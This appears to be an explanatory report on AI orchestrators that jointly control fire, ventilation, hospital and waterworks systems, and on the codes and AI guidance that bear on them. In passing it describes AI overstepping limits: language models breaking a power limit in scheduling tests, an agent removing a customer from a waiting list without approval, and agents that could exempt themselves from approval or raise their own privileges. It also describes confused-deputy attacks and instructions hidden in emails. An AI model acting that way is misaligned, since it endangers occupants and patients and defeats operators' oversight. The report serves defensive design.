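Most of the important signals travel from the fire system to the building. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Fire alarm systems can provide emergency control function of non-fire alarm systems* (2013) lists lift recall, the release of held-open doors and HVAC control as common examples. Installers make these connections with relay contacts or data gateways, according to the trade magazine SDM, and the fire system must monitor the wiring for faults.

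Some signals may go the other way, into the fire panel, including those from carbon monoxide detectors and devices that monitor fire extinguishers. NFPA's 2020 text also permits remote access for testing, diagnostics and software upgrades, under separate conditions. An orchestrator does not need that access in daily operation, and giving it that access would be comparable to giving it the engineering login that attackers used in the Triton case.

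Fire alarm connections are becoming harder to keep simple. A former member of one of the code's committees wrote in Electrical Contractor that it would be naive to expect fire alarms to stay separate from building networks. The code's 2025 edition therefore sets three security levels for fire equipment that can connect to a network. According to ESA's *Codes and Standards Are Changing for 2024 and 2025*, the highest level applies to internet-protocol connections to public networks. A direct link to a cloud-hosted AI would probably fall under that level.

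#### Which signals come first

In a combination system, the panel must show life-safety signals first, then property-protection signals, then faults in either, then everything else (Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat* (2025)). Other laws can change the order. A mass notification message, such as a warning about an armed intruder, can take priority over the fire alarm's message if a risk analysis supports it.

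That order governs what people see and hear, and other provisions determine which command controls a fan. NFPA 72 requires designers to program a combined system so that normal HVAC operation can't prevent smoke control from working. Under the International Building Code, the model for most US building codes, the firefighters' smoke-control panel has priority over every other control point in the building.

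On a BACnet network, software can apply this ranking with 16 priority levels. Level 1 is for manual life-safety commands and level 2 for automatic ones, while routine commands use much lower priorities. A fan stores the latest command at each level and acts on the highest-priority one. Ordinary BACnet doesn't check whether a device is entitled to the level it uses. An AI that could write at level 1 could override the fire system, so a gateway outside the AI should reject any level 1 command it sends.

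### Smoke in a sixth-floor lobby

Suppose an AI is saving energy in a 12-storey office on a hot afternoon. It has slowed the fans, nearly closed the outdoor-air dampers and taken two of the four lifts out of service. Then a detector finds smoke in the sixth-floor lift lobby. If the building has smoke control for each floor, the fire system might respond like this:

| Equipment | State before the alarm | Fire system's command | Purpose |
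|---|---|---|---|
| Supply fan, floor 6 | 40% speed | Stop | Avoids pushing smoke to other areas |
| Exhaust fan, floor 6 | Off | Full speed | Removes smoke |
| Supply fans, floors 5 and 7 | 40% speed | Full speed | Raises the pressure so smoke stays out |
| Return-air damper, floor 6 | Open | Close | Stops smoke from recirculating |
| Outdoor-air dampers, floors 5 and 7 | Nearly closed | Open | Supplies clean air |
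| Corridor fire doors | Held open by magnets | Release, so the doors close | Contains fire and smoke |
| Electrically locked exit doors | Locked | Unlock | Lets people leave |
| Lifts | Two running, two parked | Return to the ground floor and stay there | Keeps people from riding to the fire |

If the smoke were in the ground-floor lobby, the lifts would go to a different floor. Some tall buildings also have lifts that follow separate rules and keep running to evacuate people. In a simpler building without smoke control, the fire system may only stop the fans.

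During a fire, some fans have to stop and others have to speed up, so turning the AI off would not be enough. The fire system needs to command each fan, including any the AI has switched off. A fan that the AI had disabled through a separate switch might not start, so designers have to make sure the fire command bypasses that switch too.

Five minutes later, the AI finds the fans on floors 5 and 7 using far more power than it planned and orders them back to 40%. If the priorities are set correctly, each fan stores the order but doesn't act on it. But *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations* describes cryptic, supplier-specific equipment names as a major obstacle in buildings. If "SF-6" means a smoke fan in one wing and a supply fan in another, an engineer or an AI could assign the wrong priority long before any fire.

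When the fire system releases the equipment, each fan follows the next command in its list, which the AI may have sent hours earlier. It would be safer for the BMS to clear the AI's commands and run on its ordinary schedule until a person turns the AI back on.

An AI can also weaken fire protection without sending the fire system any command. Smoke detectors inside air ducts depend on moving air. If the AI stops a fan at night to save energy, the detector in that duct may not sense smoke from the rooms. Rooms that rely on smoke detection while the fans are off need their own detectors.

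#### Who may delay an alarm

Some buildings let trained staff investigate before the general alarm sounds. Under NFPA's 2020 text, they must acknowledge the first detector's signal within 15 seconds and then have up to 180 seconds to investigate and reset the system. The general alarm sounds at once if they miss either deadline or if another detector selected for this sequence responds.

An AI with access to cameras could acknowledge a signal in a second and might dismiss many false alarms correctly. But the provision refers to personnel, and the code has a similar rule for off-site monitoring. In the 2025 edition, only the supervising station may acknowledge certain signals, and Security Sales & Integration's *Inside the 2025 Edition of NFPA 72, Part 5* interprets this to mean that a human must be involved. An AI could still quickly show staff the right camera image without being able to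 silence an alarm.

### What independence costs

Keeping the fire system in control during emergencies uses almost no extra energy. Suppose alarms and tests interrupt the AI's control of equipment for 12 of the 8,760 hours in a year, or 0.14% of the time. If the AI otherwise saves 13% of cooling energy, the interruptions reduce that saving by about 0.02 percentage points. The main costs are separate panels, extra wiring, listed equipment and tests of every connection. Most large buildings need much of this whether or not they use AI.

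Keeping fire systems independent of the AI may also reduce safety in some cases, because an AI with data on occupancy and smoke could, in principle, choose better fan settings than a fixed plan. But its designers would have to show that it does so in rare and confusing conditions, and the results of conflict tests in home scheduling are not encouraging. Giving the AI read access to the fire panel, so that it can advise firefighters, would provide some of the benefit at much lower risk.

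The reported savings are weak evidence for letting one AI control several building systems. Google's system and the two Trane trials controlled only cooling, and the Yokohama experiment only set HVAC temperatures. None of them measured the gains from coordinating cooling with lifts or door access. Such gains are plausible, since a model with data on where people are going could cool those rooms first, but it could read that data from the lifts without controlling them.

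Fire codes don't limit how many domains or buildings an AI may control. If one cloud service ran the cooling in 1,000 buildings that each used 300 kW for it, a faulty update could switch off 300 MW at once and let all the buildings overheat. Even working fire systems would not respond, because there would be no fire.

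## Hospitals: shared software in buildings and care

A hospital has the cooling, lifts and fire protection of any large building, plus equipment that keeps patients alive. Some hospitals already use software that adjusts ventilation without waiting for staff, and a few have AI agents that work inside patients' records. An orchestrator could connect all of these domains:

| Domain | What it does | How a wrong command could cause harm |
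|---|---|---|
| Emergency power | Runs essential equipment when utility power fails | An overloaded generator shuts down |
| Medical gases | Pipes oxygen, compressed air and suction to the bedside | Pressure falls and breathing equipment stops working properly |
| Ventilation | Dilutes contaminants and controls where air flows | Infectious air escapes from an isolation room |
| Patient flow | Assigns beds, transport and staff | A patient goes to a ward without the right specialists |
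| Records | Store orders, test results and allergies | A doctor prescribes a drug without seeing an allergy |
| Connected devices | Monitor patients and deliver drugs | An alarm arrives late, or a pump gives the wrong dose |

The direction of airflow in a hospital matters as well as the volume. Air pressure in an operating theatre is normally higher than in the corridor, which keeps contaminated air out. Pressure in an isolation room for an airborne infection is normally lower than in the corridor, which keeps infectious air in. A program that swapped the two settings could give both rooms enough air and still endanger patients.

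Attacks on hospital computers have disrupted buildings and care. *Unveiling Patient-Level Harms and At-Risk Clinical Groups During Hospital Cyberattacks* reviews published cases and social media posts, including reports of staff losing track of patients when bed monitoring failed. Other reports describe failures of door access, air conditioning and laboratory fridges. These reports come from different incidents, and some are only posts by staff, so they are better evidence of what can fail than of how often it does.

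### Command centres and AI agents

A hospital command centre is a central team that uses shared data to manage beds, transfers and staffing. Varghese (2026), in *The CARE Framework*, reports that 68 of 6,093 US hospitals, about 1%, have a fully operational one that uses AI. The software takes in data on emergency department queues, staffed beds and surgery schedules, and produces discharge forecasts, bed priorities and warnings of bottlenecks.

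Worldwide totals depend on the definition. Varghese counts roughly 300 hospitals, but also reports that Saudi Arabia has connected all 308 hospitals in one national network. GE HealthCare (2025), which sells the software, counts nearly 500 hospitals and other facilities with 55,000 beds. A forecasting error in a network of that size could affect many hospitals, although people still decide where to send patients.

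The American Hospital Association's *How Hospital Command Centers Streamline Patient Flow* (2026) reports that more than 50 specialists, including nurses and ambulance dispatchers, work in AdventHealth's command centre in Florida. It also reports that three pilot hospitals at Sutter Health in California cut excess patient days by 27% in 2025, the equivalent of 12 extra beds a day. But Sutter also standardised its procedures for admitting and discharging patients, so the software may account for only part of the reduction. Varghese gives a similar warning about the savings other centres have reported.

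Newer products still mostly recommend actions. GE HealthCare launched one in September 2026 that forecasts capacity shortages up to 72 hours ahead and recalculates each patient's likely discharge date every hour. It gives nurses and managers a ranked list of suggestions, according to *GE HealthCare Launches CareIntellect for Operations* (Pennic, 2026).

AI agents complete some hospital work themselves. HLTH's *Epic, Advocate Health and ECU Health Demonstrate Early AI Agent Deployments* (2026) describes agents that automate administrative tasks inside health record software from Epic, a large supplier. Pennic's *How HonorHealth Embeds Qventus AI Teammates to Automate EHR Workflows* (2026) reports that HonorHealth, a hospital group in Arizona, is developing autonomous agents for hospital operations with the software company Qventus. When an agent changes a record, people and other programs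 may act on the change, even though the agent doesn't move any equipment itself.

No public account seems to describe a hospital in which one AI model controls both building equipment and clinical systems. In Robinson's (2026) interview, *Inside AI-Native Hospitals With NVIDIA's David Niewolny*, Niewolny says most hospital AI tools still work independently. He wants a coordinating layer of agents and robots, and points to medical centres in Taiwan that use them for cancer screening, surgery and hospital operations. NVIDIA, a chipmaker, would gain from selling the hardware for such a layer. Even the Taiwanese centres, as he describes them, use several agents working together rather than one model with authority over both the beds and the air supply.

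### Clinical data that controls ventilation

The closest existing link between building systems and care is the use of surgery schedules to control ventilation. Johnson Controls' *Smarter HVAC control for your operating room* advertises a system that combines the schedule with sensors to detect when an operating theatre is empty, then automatically reduces the airflow and restores it before staff return. The company reports that a pilot in two theatres, which were in use only 28% of the time, saved $450 per theatre per month without clinical disruption. A pilot that small is weak evidence about rare failures.

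Such links can work without AI. ACHR News' *Schneider Electric Introduces Clinical Environment Optimization Solution* describes an older product that sends admission and scheduling data to the building management system, which adjusts the ventilation and lighting to preset levels.

If an operation runs two hours late, a system that controls the theatre's airflow using only the schedule could reduce it during surgery. ASHE's *Evaluate and Implement OR Airflow Setback* (2022), guidance from a society of hospital engineers, therefore calls for an override when the airflow follows a timetable. It also recommends reducing only the airflow, not changing temperature or humidity, because the theatre can then be ready again very quickly.

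An occupancy sensor gives the ventilation controller information independent of the schedule. This protection would be much weaker if an orchestrator managed the schedule and also decided whether to accept the sensor's reading. If it had wrongly marked the operation as finished, it might attribute movement in the room to cleaners. It would be safer for the local controller to keep the airflow up whenever either the schedule or the sensor indicates that the theatre is in use.

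### Three branches of emergency power

Emergency power has some of the most specific rules on separation in a hospital. In the US, NFPA 99, the code for health care facilities, begins with the harm that a power failure could do in each space. NIH's *Electrical Design of Healthcare Facilities* (2026) summarises the four risk categories. Failure could cause major injury or death in category 1, minor injury in category 2, discomfort in category 3, and no effect on patients in category 4. Category 1 spaces need a Type 1 essential electrical system, which has three branches:

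| Branch | Examples of what it supplies | When power returns |
|---|---|---|
| Life safety | Escape lighting, exit signs, alarms, emergency communications, lift cab lights and controls | Within about 10 seconds |
| Critical | Lighting for patient care, nurse call, coronary care, emergency treatment areas | Within about 10 seconds |
| Equipment | Suction pumps, medical air compressors, smoke control, heating, lift motors, ventilation for surgery and isolation rooms | Automatically after the other two branches, or by hand for some loads |

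The delay prevents too many large motors from starting at once, since a motor can draw several times its normal current as it starts. An activity that depends on two branches can therefore regain power in stages. A surgeon gets light before the theatre's ventilation restarts, and a lift may have working lights and an intercom before it can move. A working draft of the US electrical code (NFPA, 2024), which repeats the wording of NFPA 99, specifies that equipment-branch loads restart at suitable intervals after the life safety and critical branches have power.

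Each branch normally has its own transfer switch, which moves it from utility power to the generators. The life safety and critical branches also need wiring separate from other circuits. A short circuit in a medical air compressor should therefore not disable the exit signs or the intensive care monitors. If the critical branch fails, people should still have light and alarms to help them leave.

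Health Facilities Management explains that the code also lets hospitals connect only listed loads to the life safety branch, with no exceptions. An orchestrator's server probably wouldn't qualify, so the hospital has to be able to light its exits and sound its alarms without the server.

In small facilities, one transfer switch may serve several branches of the essential system if the maximum demand on that system is no more than 150 kVA (at most 150 kW). In effect, the rule allows shared equipment only where the consequences of a failure, measured by electrical load, are below a set limit.

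Above that size, the branches may still depend on the same generators and fuel, so separate wiring can't keep them running if every generator floods. Electrical Contractor's *Power to the Branches* says that hospitals in the area hit by Hurricane Katrina in 2005 lost both utility power and emergency power for their life safety and critical branches.

An orchestrator could create a similar problem by overloading the generators. Suppose they can supply 1,500 kW and the three branches need 1,300 kW. The orchestrator then adds a 400 kW chiller to protect patients from the heat, bringing demand to 1,700 kW. EC&M's *NFPA 99 and the NEC*, which describes an older edition of the code, explains that optional loads must not transfer to the generators if they would overload them, and must disconnect automatically if an overload occurs. The orchestrator could still choose which optional loads to run,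 as long as it can't disable the automatic disconnection.

The orchestrator could also weaken emergency power by changing the maintenance calendar. NFPA 99 requires generator tests 12 times a year, at intervals of 20 to 40 days. Moving a test to avoid a heatwave is reasonable, but if the orchestrator kept postponing it week after week, a faulty generator could go unnoticed. The 40-day limit prevents this if the hospital enforces it independently of the orchestrator.

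Some protections for medical gases need no software. A large oxygen tank can supply a hospital under its own pressure, and staff can isolate part of the piping with hand-operated valves. The alarms for abnormal gas pressure are on the life safety branch, so they keep working if the compressors lose power.

### Medical devices on a shared network

IEC 80001-1, *Application of risk management for IT-networks incorporating medical devices* (2021), is the international standard for connecting medical devices to a hospital's network. It sets requirements for managing risk before, during and after a health IT system is connected. The hospital has to protect safety, effectiveness and security together, since a measure that helps one can harm another. For example, blocking all outside connections to an infusion pump would improve security but could stop the pump from receiving a corrected list of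 drug limits.

The hospital assigns responsibility for the risks, works out what could go wrong, adds controls and checks that they work. It repeats this from purchase and installation through to removal. Suppose it connects its patient alarm network to an AI that analyses video from 200 rooms. Its engineers would need to find out whether the video could delay an alarm. They might reserve network capacity for the alarms or move the cameras to another network.

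The standard doesn't limit how many devices a network may have or how many one program may control, and it doesn't require a separate network for every clinical function. Like IEC 61511, it is voluntary by default. Because it focuses on health software, a hospital could follow it for the infusion pumps and leave out the ventilation controllers, unless somebody recognised that both affect the same patients.

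Whether medical-device law covers software depends on the software's purpose. In the US, a 2016 law excludes software for running a health facility, such as scheduling and admissions systems, from the definition of a medical device. It also excludes software that advises clinicians if they can review the basis for each recommendation themselves and the software meets several other conditions. Software that analyses signals from a heart monitor or controls an infusion pump is normally a device, so its manufacturer must meet Food and Drug Administration (FDA) requirements.

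Under the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, software that informs diagnosis or treatment goes into a higher risk class if an error could cause serious injury, and into the highest if it could cause death or irreversible harm.

An orchestrator could combine functions that fall on different sides of these lines. Assigning a free bed is normally administrative, and changing a ward's airflow is ordinary building control. But a function that moves a patient to intensive care because the software predicts heart failure is probably a device. When the FDA reviews a product that mixes device and other functions, it may consider how the other functions affect the device. An orchestrator that only assigned beds and controlled airflow might have no device function, in which case the FDA would have no device to review.

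### The CrowdStrike outage

On 19 July 2024, the cybersecurity company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update for its Falcon software to millions of Windows computers at once. The computers crashed, and technicians had to repair each one by hand because they couldn't send the fix over the internet. Hospitals use such software on computers that do many different jobs, so the outage is a rare chance to measure what happens when one shared component fails.

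Tully, Rao and colleagues (2025), in *Patient Care Technology Disruptions Associated With the CrowdStrike Outage*, studied US hospitals that use Epic's records. They monitored the hospitals from outside, from 5 July to 3 August 2024, in two ways:

- Every three hours, they checked which of the hospitals' public internet addresses responded. They counted a disruption when the number differed from the previous two weeks by at least two standard deviations, a measure of ordinary variation.
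- Every 2.5 hours, they tested the connections that hospitals use to exchange health records with outside programs.

They detected disruptions at 759 of 2,232 hospitals, or 34.0%. Address checks alone found 460 of these, record-connection tests alone found 206, and both found the other 93. Four researchers then examined 1,098 disrupted services, using web pages and other public clues to work out what each one did:

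| Type of service | Number | Share | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient care | 239 | 21.8% | Record access, medical images, fetal monitoring |
| Hospital operations | 169 | 15.4% | Staff schedules, patient-flow systems, printers |
| Research | 58 | 5.3% | Clinical trial databases |
| Not relevant or unknown | 631 | 57.5% | Donation pages, software test sites |

(The published categories add up to 1,097.)

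Tully and colleagues report recovery within six hours in 58.1% of cases and outages of more than 48 hours in 7.8%. They describe these as shares of services, but the percentages fit a total of 553, the number of hospitals that the address checks identified. The record connections had a median outage of 5.1 hours across 52 organisations, which run 299 hospitals.

The study can't show how many patients came to harm. A dead internet address may belong to a service that staff could still use inside the building, and the researchers didn't confirm the disruptions with hospital staff. Services in the cloud or behind firewalls were harder to observe, and hospitals that don't use Epic were outside the sample. CrowdStrike objected that the researchers hadn't checked whether the affected networks ran its software, and pointed to a Microsoft cloud outage at around the same time. Some of the 759 cases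 may therefore have had another cause. But the day was clearly unusual, because the researchers recorded 128 outages of record connections, against an average of six a day in the previous two weeks.

Keeping medical images and staff schedules on separate computers gave little protection if both computers ran the same security program. The beta-factor model describes this kind of common-cause failure, which occurred even though the program made no clinical decisions. Releasing the update in batches, as DNV proposes for inverters, would probably have revealed the fault before it reached most hospitals.

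An orchestrator's crash might do less damage than Falcon's, which stopped the computers themselves, because an orchestrator usually runs outside the equipment it commands. A ventilation controller, for example, can keep its last safe settings when the orchestrator goes offline, but wrong commands wouldn't trigger that fallback.

Hospitals also need people who can work without the software. Healthcare Brew's *Checking in on Mass General Brigham two years after the CrowdStrike outage* reports that the Boston hospital group has since reviewed how it prepares for downtime, when clinicians record patient information on paper. Paper is a workable fallback for keeping records, but not for controlling equipment such as ventilation fans.

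### Two safe actions that conflict

Suppose a ward has 24 beds, six patients and a ventilation system that normally supplies 720 litres of clean air per second. The hospital requires at least 30 litres per second for each patient. (Real rules usually specify how often the air in each type of room must change, but a figure per patient makes the conflict easier to follow.)

At 10:00, the orchestrator requests a reduction in the ward's ventilation to 360 litres per second so that a technician can replace a filter. The ventilation check divides this by the six patients in the ward, gets 60 litres per second each, and approves. At the same time, the orchestrator requests the transfer of 12 patients to the ward from a crowded emergency department. The bed check confirms that there are enough clean beds and nurses. It uses the normal ventilation rate, which would give 18 patients 40 litres per second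 each, and also approves. Half an hour later, the 18 patients have only 20 litres per second each.

| Patients | Airflow (litres per second) | Air per patient | Relative risk of infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 720 | 120 | 1 |
| 6 | 360 | 60 | 2 |
| 18 | 720 | 40 | about 10 |
| 18 | 360 | 20 | about 20 |

The last column is a rough estimate of how many patients would catch an airborne infection from each other. It assumes that air mixes throughout the ward and that every patient is equally likely to arrive infected. Each of n patients could infect n − 1 others, so the risk is proportional to n(n − 1) divided by the airflow. Crowding accounts for most of the increase, but halving the airflow adds about ten times as much risk with 18 patients as with six.

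Refusing to move patients out of the emergency department isn't automatically safer, because they may be sharing air in a packed corridor while they wait for treatment.

This conflict is also the best argument for a coordinating system. A bed manager and a maintenance engineer working in different offices might not know about each other's plans. An orchestrator with both sets of data could postpone the filter change until the afternoon. Or it could move six patients now, since 360 litres per second is exactly enough for 12, and find beds elsewhere for the rest. However, *Designing Governance Boundaries for Hospital Bed Management* points out that a free bed elsewhere may be in a ward whose staff are less suited to the patient's condition.

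Even with the data, the orchestrator might break the air requirement when under pressure to empty the emergency department, much as some language models broke the power limit in the home-scheduling tests. The hospital should therefore enforce the combined limit in ordinary software outside the model.

That software has to account for approved actions that haven't happened yet. When it approves the filter change, it could lower the ward's limit to 12 patients until the technician finishes, and the bed check would then reject the transfer of 12. If the transfer were approved first, the ventilation check would use the expected total of 18 patients and reject any airflow below 540 litres per second. Without these reservations, both requests could pass because each check would rely on conditions that the other request was about to change.

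A reservation system can prevent this conflict even if different programs control the beds and the fans, so the hospital doesn't need one orchestrator with authority over both. But someone has to anticipate the conflict before the system can be set up to prevent it. The six domains in the table at the start form 15 pairs, and many harmful combinations will involve three or more domains. An AI with read access to all six could look for conflicts the engineers missed and warn staff about them, without being able to move a patient or stop a fan.

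## AI guidance, standards and law for critical infrastructure

Engineers and regulators wrote most existing rules on shared control with ordinary software or human operators in mind. Since December 2025, cybersecurity agencies have added advice on AI, and the EU has revised its AI law. How much each of these documents would restrict an orchestrator depends on whether the document is binding, covers AI that controls equipment, requires independent protection, and limits how many systems one controller may run.

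A waterworks is a good test case, because water supply falls under nearly all of them. Suppose one orchestrator controls the pumps, the chlorine dosing and the backup generator. The works normally pumps 10,000 litres a minute and adds 10 grams of chlorine a minute, which gives 1 milligram per litre. One night, the orchestrator slows the pumps to 1,000 litres a minute to save electricity and leaves the dosing alone. The concentration rises to 10 milligrams per litre, two and a half times the annual average that US rules allow. (Many real waterworks adjust the dose to the flow automatically, but an orchestrator with control of both could override that link.)

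### The December 2025 guidance

The most relevant advice is *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Nine agencies from seven countries, including CISA and the Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre, published it on 3 December 2025. The guidance is voluntary and covers machine learning, language models and AI agents. Its definition of operational technology includes building management, fire control and door access, so it applies to hospitals as well as waterworks. BP, several security companies and some Australian infrastructure organisations contributed to it.

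CISA and ASD's ACSC advise that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in OT. By safety they mean preventing physical harm. They reason that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions on its own, and that a language model can produce plausible but false data, which could also mislead operators. Under this advice, a language model at the waterworks shouldn't decide whether a high chlorine reading is a reason to stop dosing. It could still choose pump speeds, which looks like an ordinary operating decision, but a change in pump speed made the water unsafe. The guidance has no test for separating safety decisions from ordinary ones. Separating them is harder for an orchestrator because its ordinary decisions can become dangerous in combination.

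The agencies also say that companies typically use predictive models close to the equipment, for example to spot a failing pump, and language models on business networks, sometimes with data exported from OT. Using a language model to set pump speeds would go beyond the uses they list, but the list only gives examples and doesn't prohibit other uses.

#### Human involvement

The agencies want operators to limit active control by AI without a human in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it. They don't ask for a ban. A person could hardly approve every command, since the orchestrator would send 864 a day if it adjusted three domains every five minutes. Google's staff found it too much work to carry out even one system's cooling recommendations by hand.

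Where AI changes the control logic, the guidance suggests using safety thresholds, alternative sensors or changes of state to bring in a person. For example, the waterworks could let the orchestrator act on its own while a separate sensor reads less than 2 milligrams of chlorine per litre, and require an operator's approval above that. The operator would then see a few unusual cases instead of 864 routine ones.

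#### Sending data out

The agencies prefer designs in which the control network pushes data out, so that the AI has no lasting connection into it:

1. The control network sends copies of its readings to an outside server, through a one-way link where possible.
2. The AI reads the copies and makes a recommendation.
3. An operator decides whether to enter it.

An attacker who takes over the AI then has no standing route to the pumps. This design suits an AI that only advises, but an orchestrator has to send commands into the control network. As a compromise, a computer inside that network could fetch the orchestrator's proposed settings every five minutes, reject any outside fixed limits and apply the rest. The orchestrator would still control the pumps, but only through a few settings kept within those limits.

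#### Returning to conventional or manual control

The guidance also calls for failsafe mechanisms that return a process to conventional automation or manual operation. Operators should set thresholds for switching away from the AI, such as a minimum level of performance, and their emergency plans should cover how to bypass or replace it. The agencies warn that staff who rely on AI may lose the skills they need when it fails.

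Only 15% of respondents to a survey by the SANS Institute, a cybersecurity training organisation, said their organisations could fully sustain manual operation beyond 48 hours, according to The IT Nerd's 2026 article *New report urges stronger OT security as AI-powered attacks threaten critical infrastructure*. Others could presumably maintain a reduced service, but conventional automation still seems the better fallback state for most equipment, especially when one orchestrator's failure would force staff to run several domains by hand at once.

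#### Coupling and missing standards

The agencies list a higher risk of cascading failure, "due to tighter coupling of actions", among the possible effects of unreliable AI. This is the main concern about orchestrators. To address it, the agencies recommend governance, testing, monitoring and failsafes, but they set no limit on the number of systems, sites or megawatts one AI may control.

The agencies also warn that international technical standards for AI are mostly written for ordinary IT. Before a waterworks installs a new version of a model, it has to find out how that version handles its pumps, whereas an office can install the update overnight and reverse it in the morning. The agencies still recommend three documents from ETSI, a European standards body, but advise operators to check whether each one suits their equipment.

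### Guidance on AI agents

Newer guidance is stricter, though also voluntary. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), released by six agencies from five countries on 1 May 2026, recommends using AI agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never giving them broad or unrestricted access, especially to critical systems. Read literally, this would rule out the waterworks' orchestrator, since chlorine dosing is not low-risk.

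However, the agencies wrote the document mainly for IT and refer readers to the December 2025 guidance for governance in OT. Operators therefore have two different standards. Under the December guidance, an operator could let an AI adjust the dosing within limits, while the later document seems to limit an agent to little more than tasks such as changing the office lighting.

The agencies describe an agent's privileges, meaning what it has permission to do, as a key concern, alongside risks from its design, behaviour and connections and from unclear accountability. In one hypothetical case, a company gives a purchasing agent access to its financial systems, email and contracts. An attacker breaks into a minor tool that the agent uses and gains all the agent's privileges. The attacker can then change contracts and approve payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent performed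 each action. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy. At the waterworks, the minor tool could be a weather service, and the privileges would include control of the pumps and the chlorine.

ASD's ACSC and its partners suggest dividing the work among roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator". They don't define each role in detail, but the waterworks could apply the idea like this:

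| Role | What it may do | What it may not do |
|---|---|---|
| Reader | Read emails, forecasts and sensor data, and pass on selected numbers | Plan or send commands |
| Orchestrator | Plan how the pumps, dosing and generator should work together | Log in to any equipment |
| Actuator, one for each domain | Carry out requests from a fixed list | Read outside text or command another domain |

Instructions hidden in an email would then reach only the Reader, which has no access to equipment. An attacker who took over the dosing Actuator would not gain control of the pumps. But the division protects much less against bad plans. If the Orchestrator sends an instruction to slow the pumps, the pump Actuator will carry it out because it is an ordinary request.

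The agencies suggest that several agents should approve actions with moderate stakes, and that a human should also approve those with high stakes. Designers or operators should decide which actions need human approval, because an agent that made this decision could exempt itself. Agents also shouldn't be able to change their own privileges. Approval by several agents gives less protection if they all run on the same model and are prone to the same mistake.

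The guidance comes closest to limiting span of control where it advises organisations to separate high-risk agents into "distinct domains", so that a failure in one can't spread far. The agencies seem to mean security domains rather than sets of equipment. Each organisation decides which agents are high-risk and how much a domain may contain, so a company could put its whole waterworks in a single domain.

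In August, ASD (2026) repeated the advice to keep agents to low-risk tasks after an agent removed another customer from a waiting list. The removal achieved what the agent's user wanted, but the user had not approved it and the agent couldn't reverse it. A hospital agent that did the same with a waiting list for beds could harm a patient its user didn't know about.

*Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026) adds voluntary steps for shutting down agents that break their limits. The steps are mainly for organisations that train or test agents.

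### Security zones and shared logins

IEC 62443, a series of standards for the security of industrial control systems, offers a more concrete way to restrict what one login can reach. Owners group equipment with similar security needs into zones and connect the zones only through controlled channels called conduits. They set a target security level for each zone and conduit. Level 1 protects against casual or accidental violations, and level 4 protects against skilled attackers with large resources.

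The waterworks might have these zones:

| Zone | Equipment | Target level | Conduits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | Email, billing, maintenance records | 1 | Receives readings from the pump zone |
| Pumps and power | Pump controllers, generator | 2 | Exchanges flow data with the dosing zone |
| Dosing | Chlorine pump and its controller | 3 | Exchanges flow data with the pump zone |
| Safety | Independent chlorine sensor and shutoff | 3 | Sends alarms to the pump zone and accepts no commands |

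The standard requires owners to keep safety equipment logically or physically separate from other equipment. If they can't, they must treat the whole zone as safety-related.

Suppose an attacker in the office zone has a 10% chance of getting through each conduit. The dosing zone is two conduits away, so the chance of reaching it is 1%. The waterworks then installs its orchestrator in the office zone, where it can read forecasts and electricity prices, and gives it logins for the pumps and the dosing. If the attacker also has a 10% chance of taking over the orchestrator, the chance of reaching the dosing zone rises to about 11%, and in most of those cases the attacker gets access to the pumps as well.

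If the orchestrator also had a login for the safety zone, the attacker could both raise the dose and disable the shutoff. The network diagram would still show separate zones, but they would work as one for anyone with the orchestrator's logins. By the standard's logic, the orchestrator should therefore meet the highest target level of any zone it can command, which is a good reason to keep it out of the office network.

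The waterworks could keep its zones more separate by putting the orchestrator in its own zone and giving it a different short-lived login for each other zone except the safety zone, for which it would have no login. A stolen pump login would then not work for the dosing system.

None of this would prevent the original mistake. The pump zone would accept an authorised request for a lower speed, and the dosing zone would receive no new command. Security levels describe how well a zone resists people who break its rules, but the orchestrator broke no rules. The independent chlorine sensor would detect the mistake because it measures the water, regardless of who sent which command.

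A company must follow IEC 62443 only if a law, a regulator or a contract requires it. The standard wasn't written for AI, but it covers any software that sends commands to control systems. It doesn't limit how many zones one program may enter.

### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which is binding, treats an AI system as high-risk if its provider intends it as a safety component in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The provider is the company that develops the system or sells it under its own name. Hospitals and ships aren't on the list, although the Act covers some hospital equipment, such as lifts and medical devices, as products.

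#### When an orchestrator is a safety component

In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) changed the test for a safety component. AI that a company uses solely for non-safety aspects of performance optimisation, service efficiency or automation no longer qualifies, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. The waterworks' orchestrator would still be a safety component if a fault could put dangerous amounts of chlorine in the water, even if its supplier sold it purely as a way to cut electricity bills.

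It is less clear whether the orchestrator is high-risk if a separate sensor stops the dosing at 3 milligrams per litre. The supplier could argue that a faulty orchestrator then endangers nobody, and the amended definition doesn't specify whether to judge the AI with or without other safeguards. If the supplier is right, the orchestrator would fall outside the high-risk rules. This would give the waterworks an incentive to install the sensor, but nobody would have to check under the Act whether the orchestrator could switch the sensor off.

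A recital (an explanatory passage) in the original Act describes safety components of critical infrastructure as systems that protect the infrastructure but aren't necessary for it to function. An orchestrator that runs the pumps may well be necessary, so it may not fit this description. The exception for dangerous failures seems to be the stronger basis for treating it as a safety component, since that exception is in the binding text.

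#### What a high-risk orchestrator would need

The provider of a high-risk system must manage its risks, make it keep logs, and design it so that people can oversee it and stop it in a safe state. The system must also be robust, and the Act lists backup or fail-safe plans as one way to achieve this. These requirements are weaker than IEC 61511's separation of control and safety systems. A provider could meet them with a stop button and a backup program, without a safeguard that acts when nobody has noticed the problem.

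The EU AI Act doesn't limit how many pumps, domains or cities one high-risk system may control. Providers will have to register these systems, but the register mainly describes the product and lists the countries where it is available, so a regulator couldn't use it to count how many people depend on one model for their water.

#### Dates and exemptions

The high-risk rules were due to start in August 2026. For infrastructure, they now apply from 2 December 2027, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the amendments. For AI in products such as lifts, they apply from 2 August 2028 (SCL's *European Parliament and Council of the EU agree Digital Omnibus on AI*). Lawmakers delayed the rules because the technical standards and national authorities weren't ready.

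The amendments also moved machinery to separate rules. The Commission has to add equivalent AI requirements to the EU's machinery law, and they should apply by 2 August 2028.

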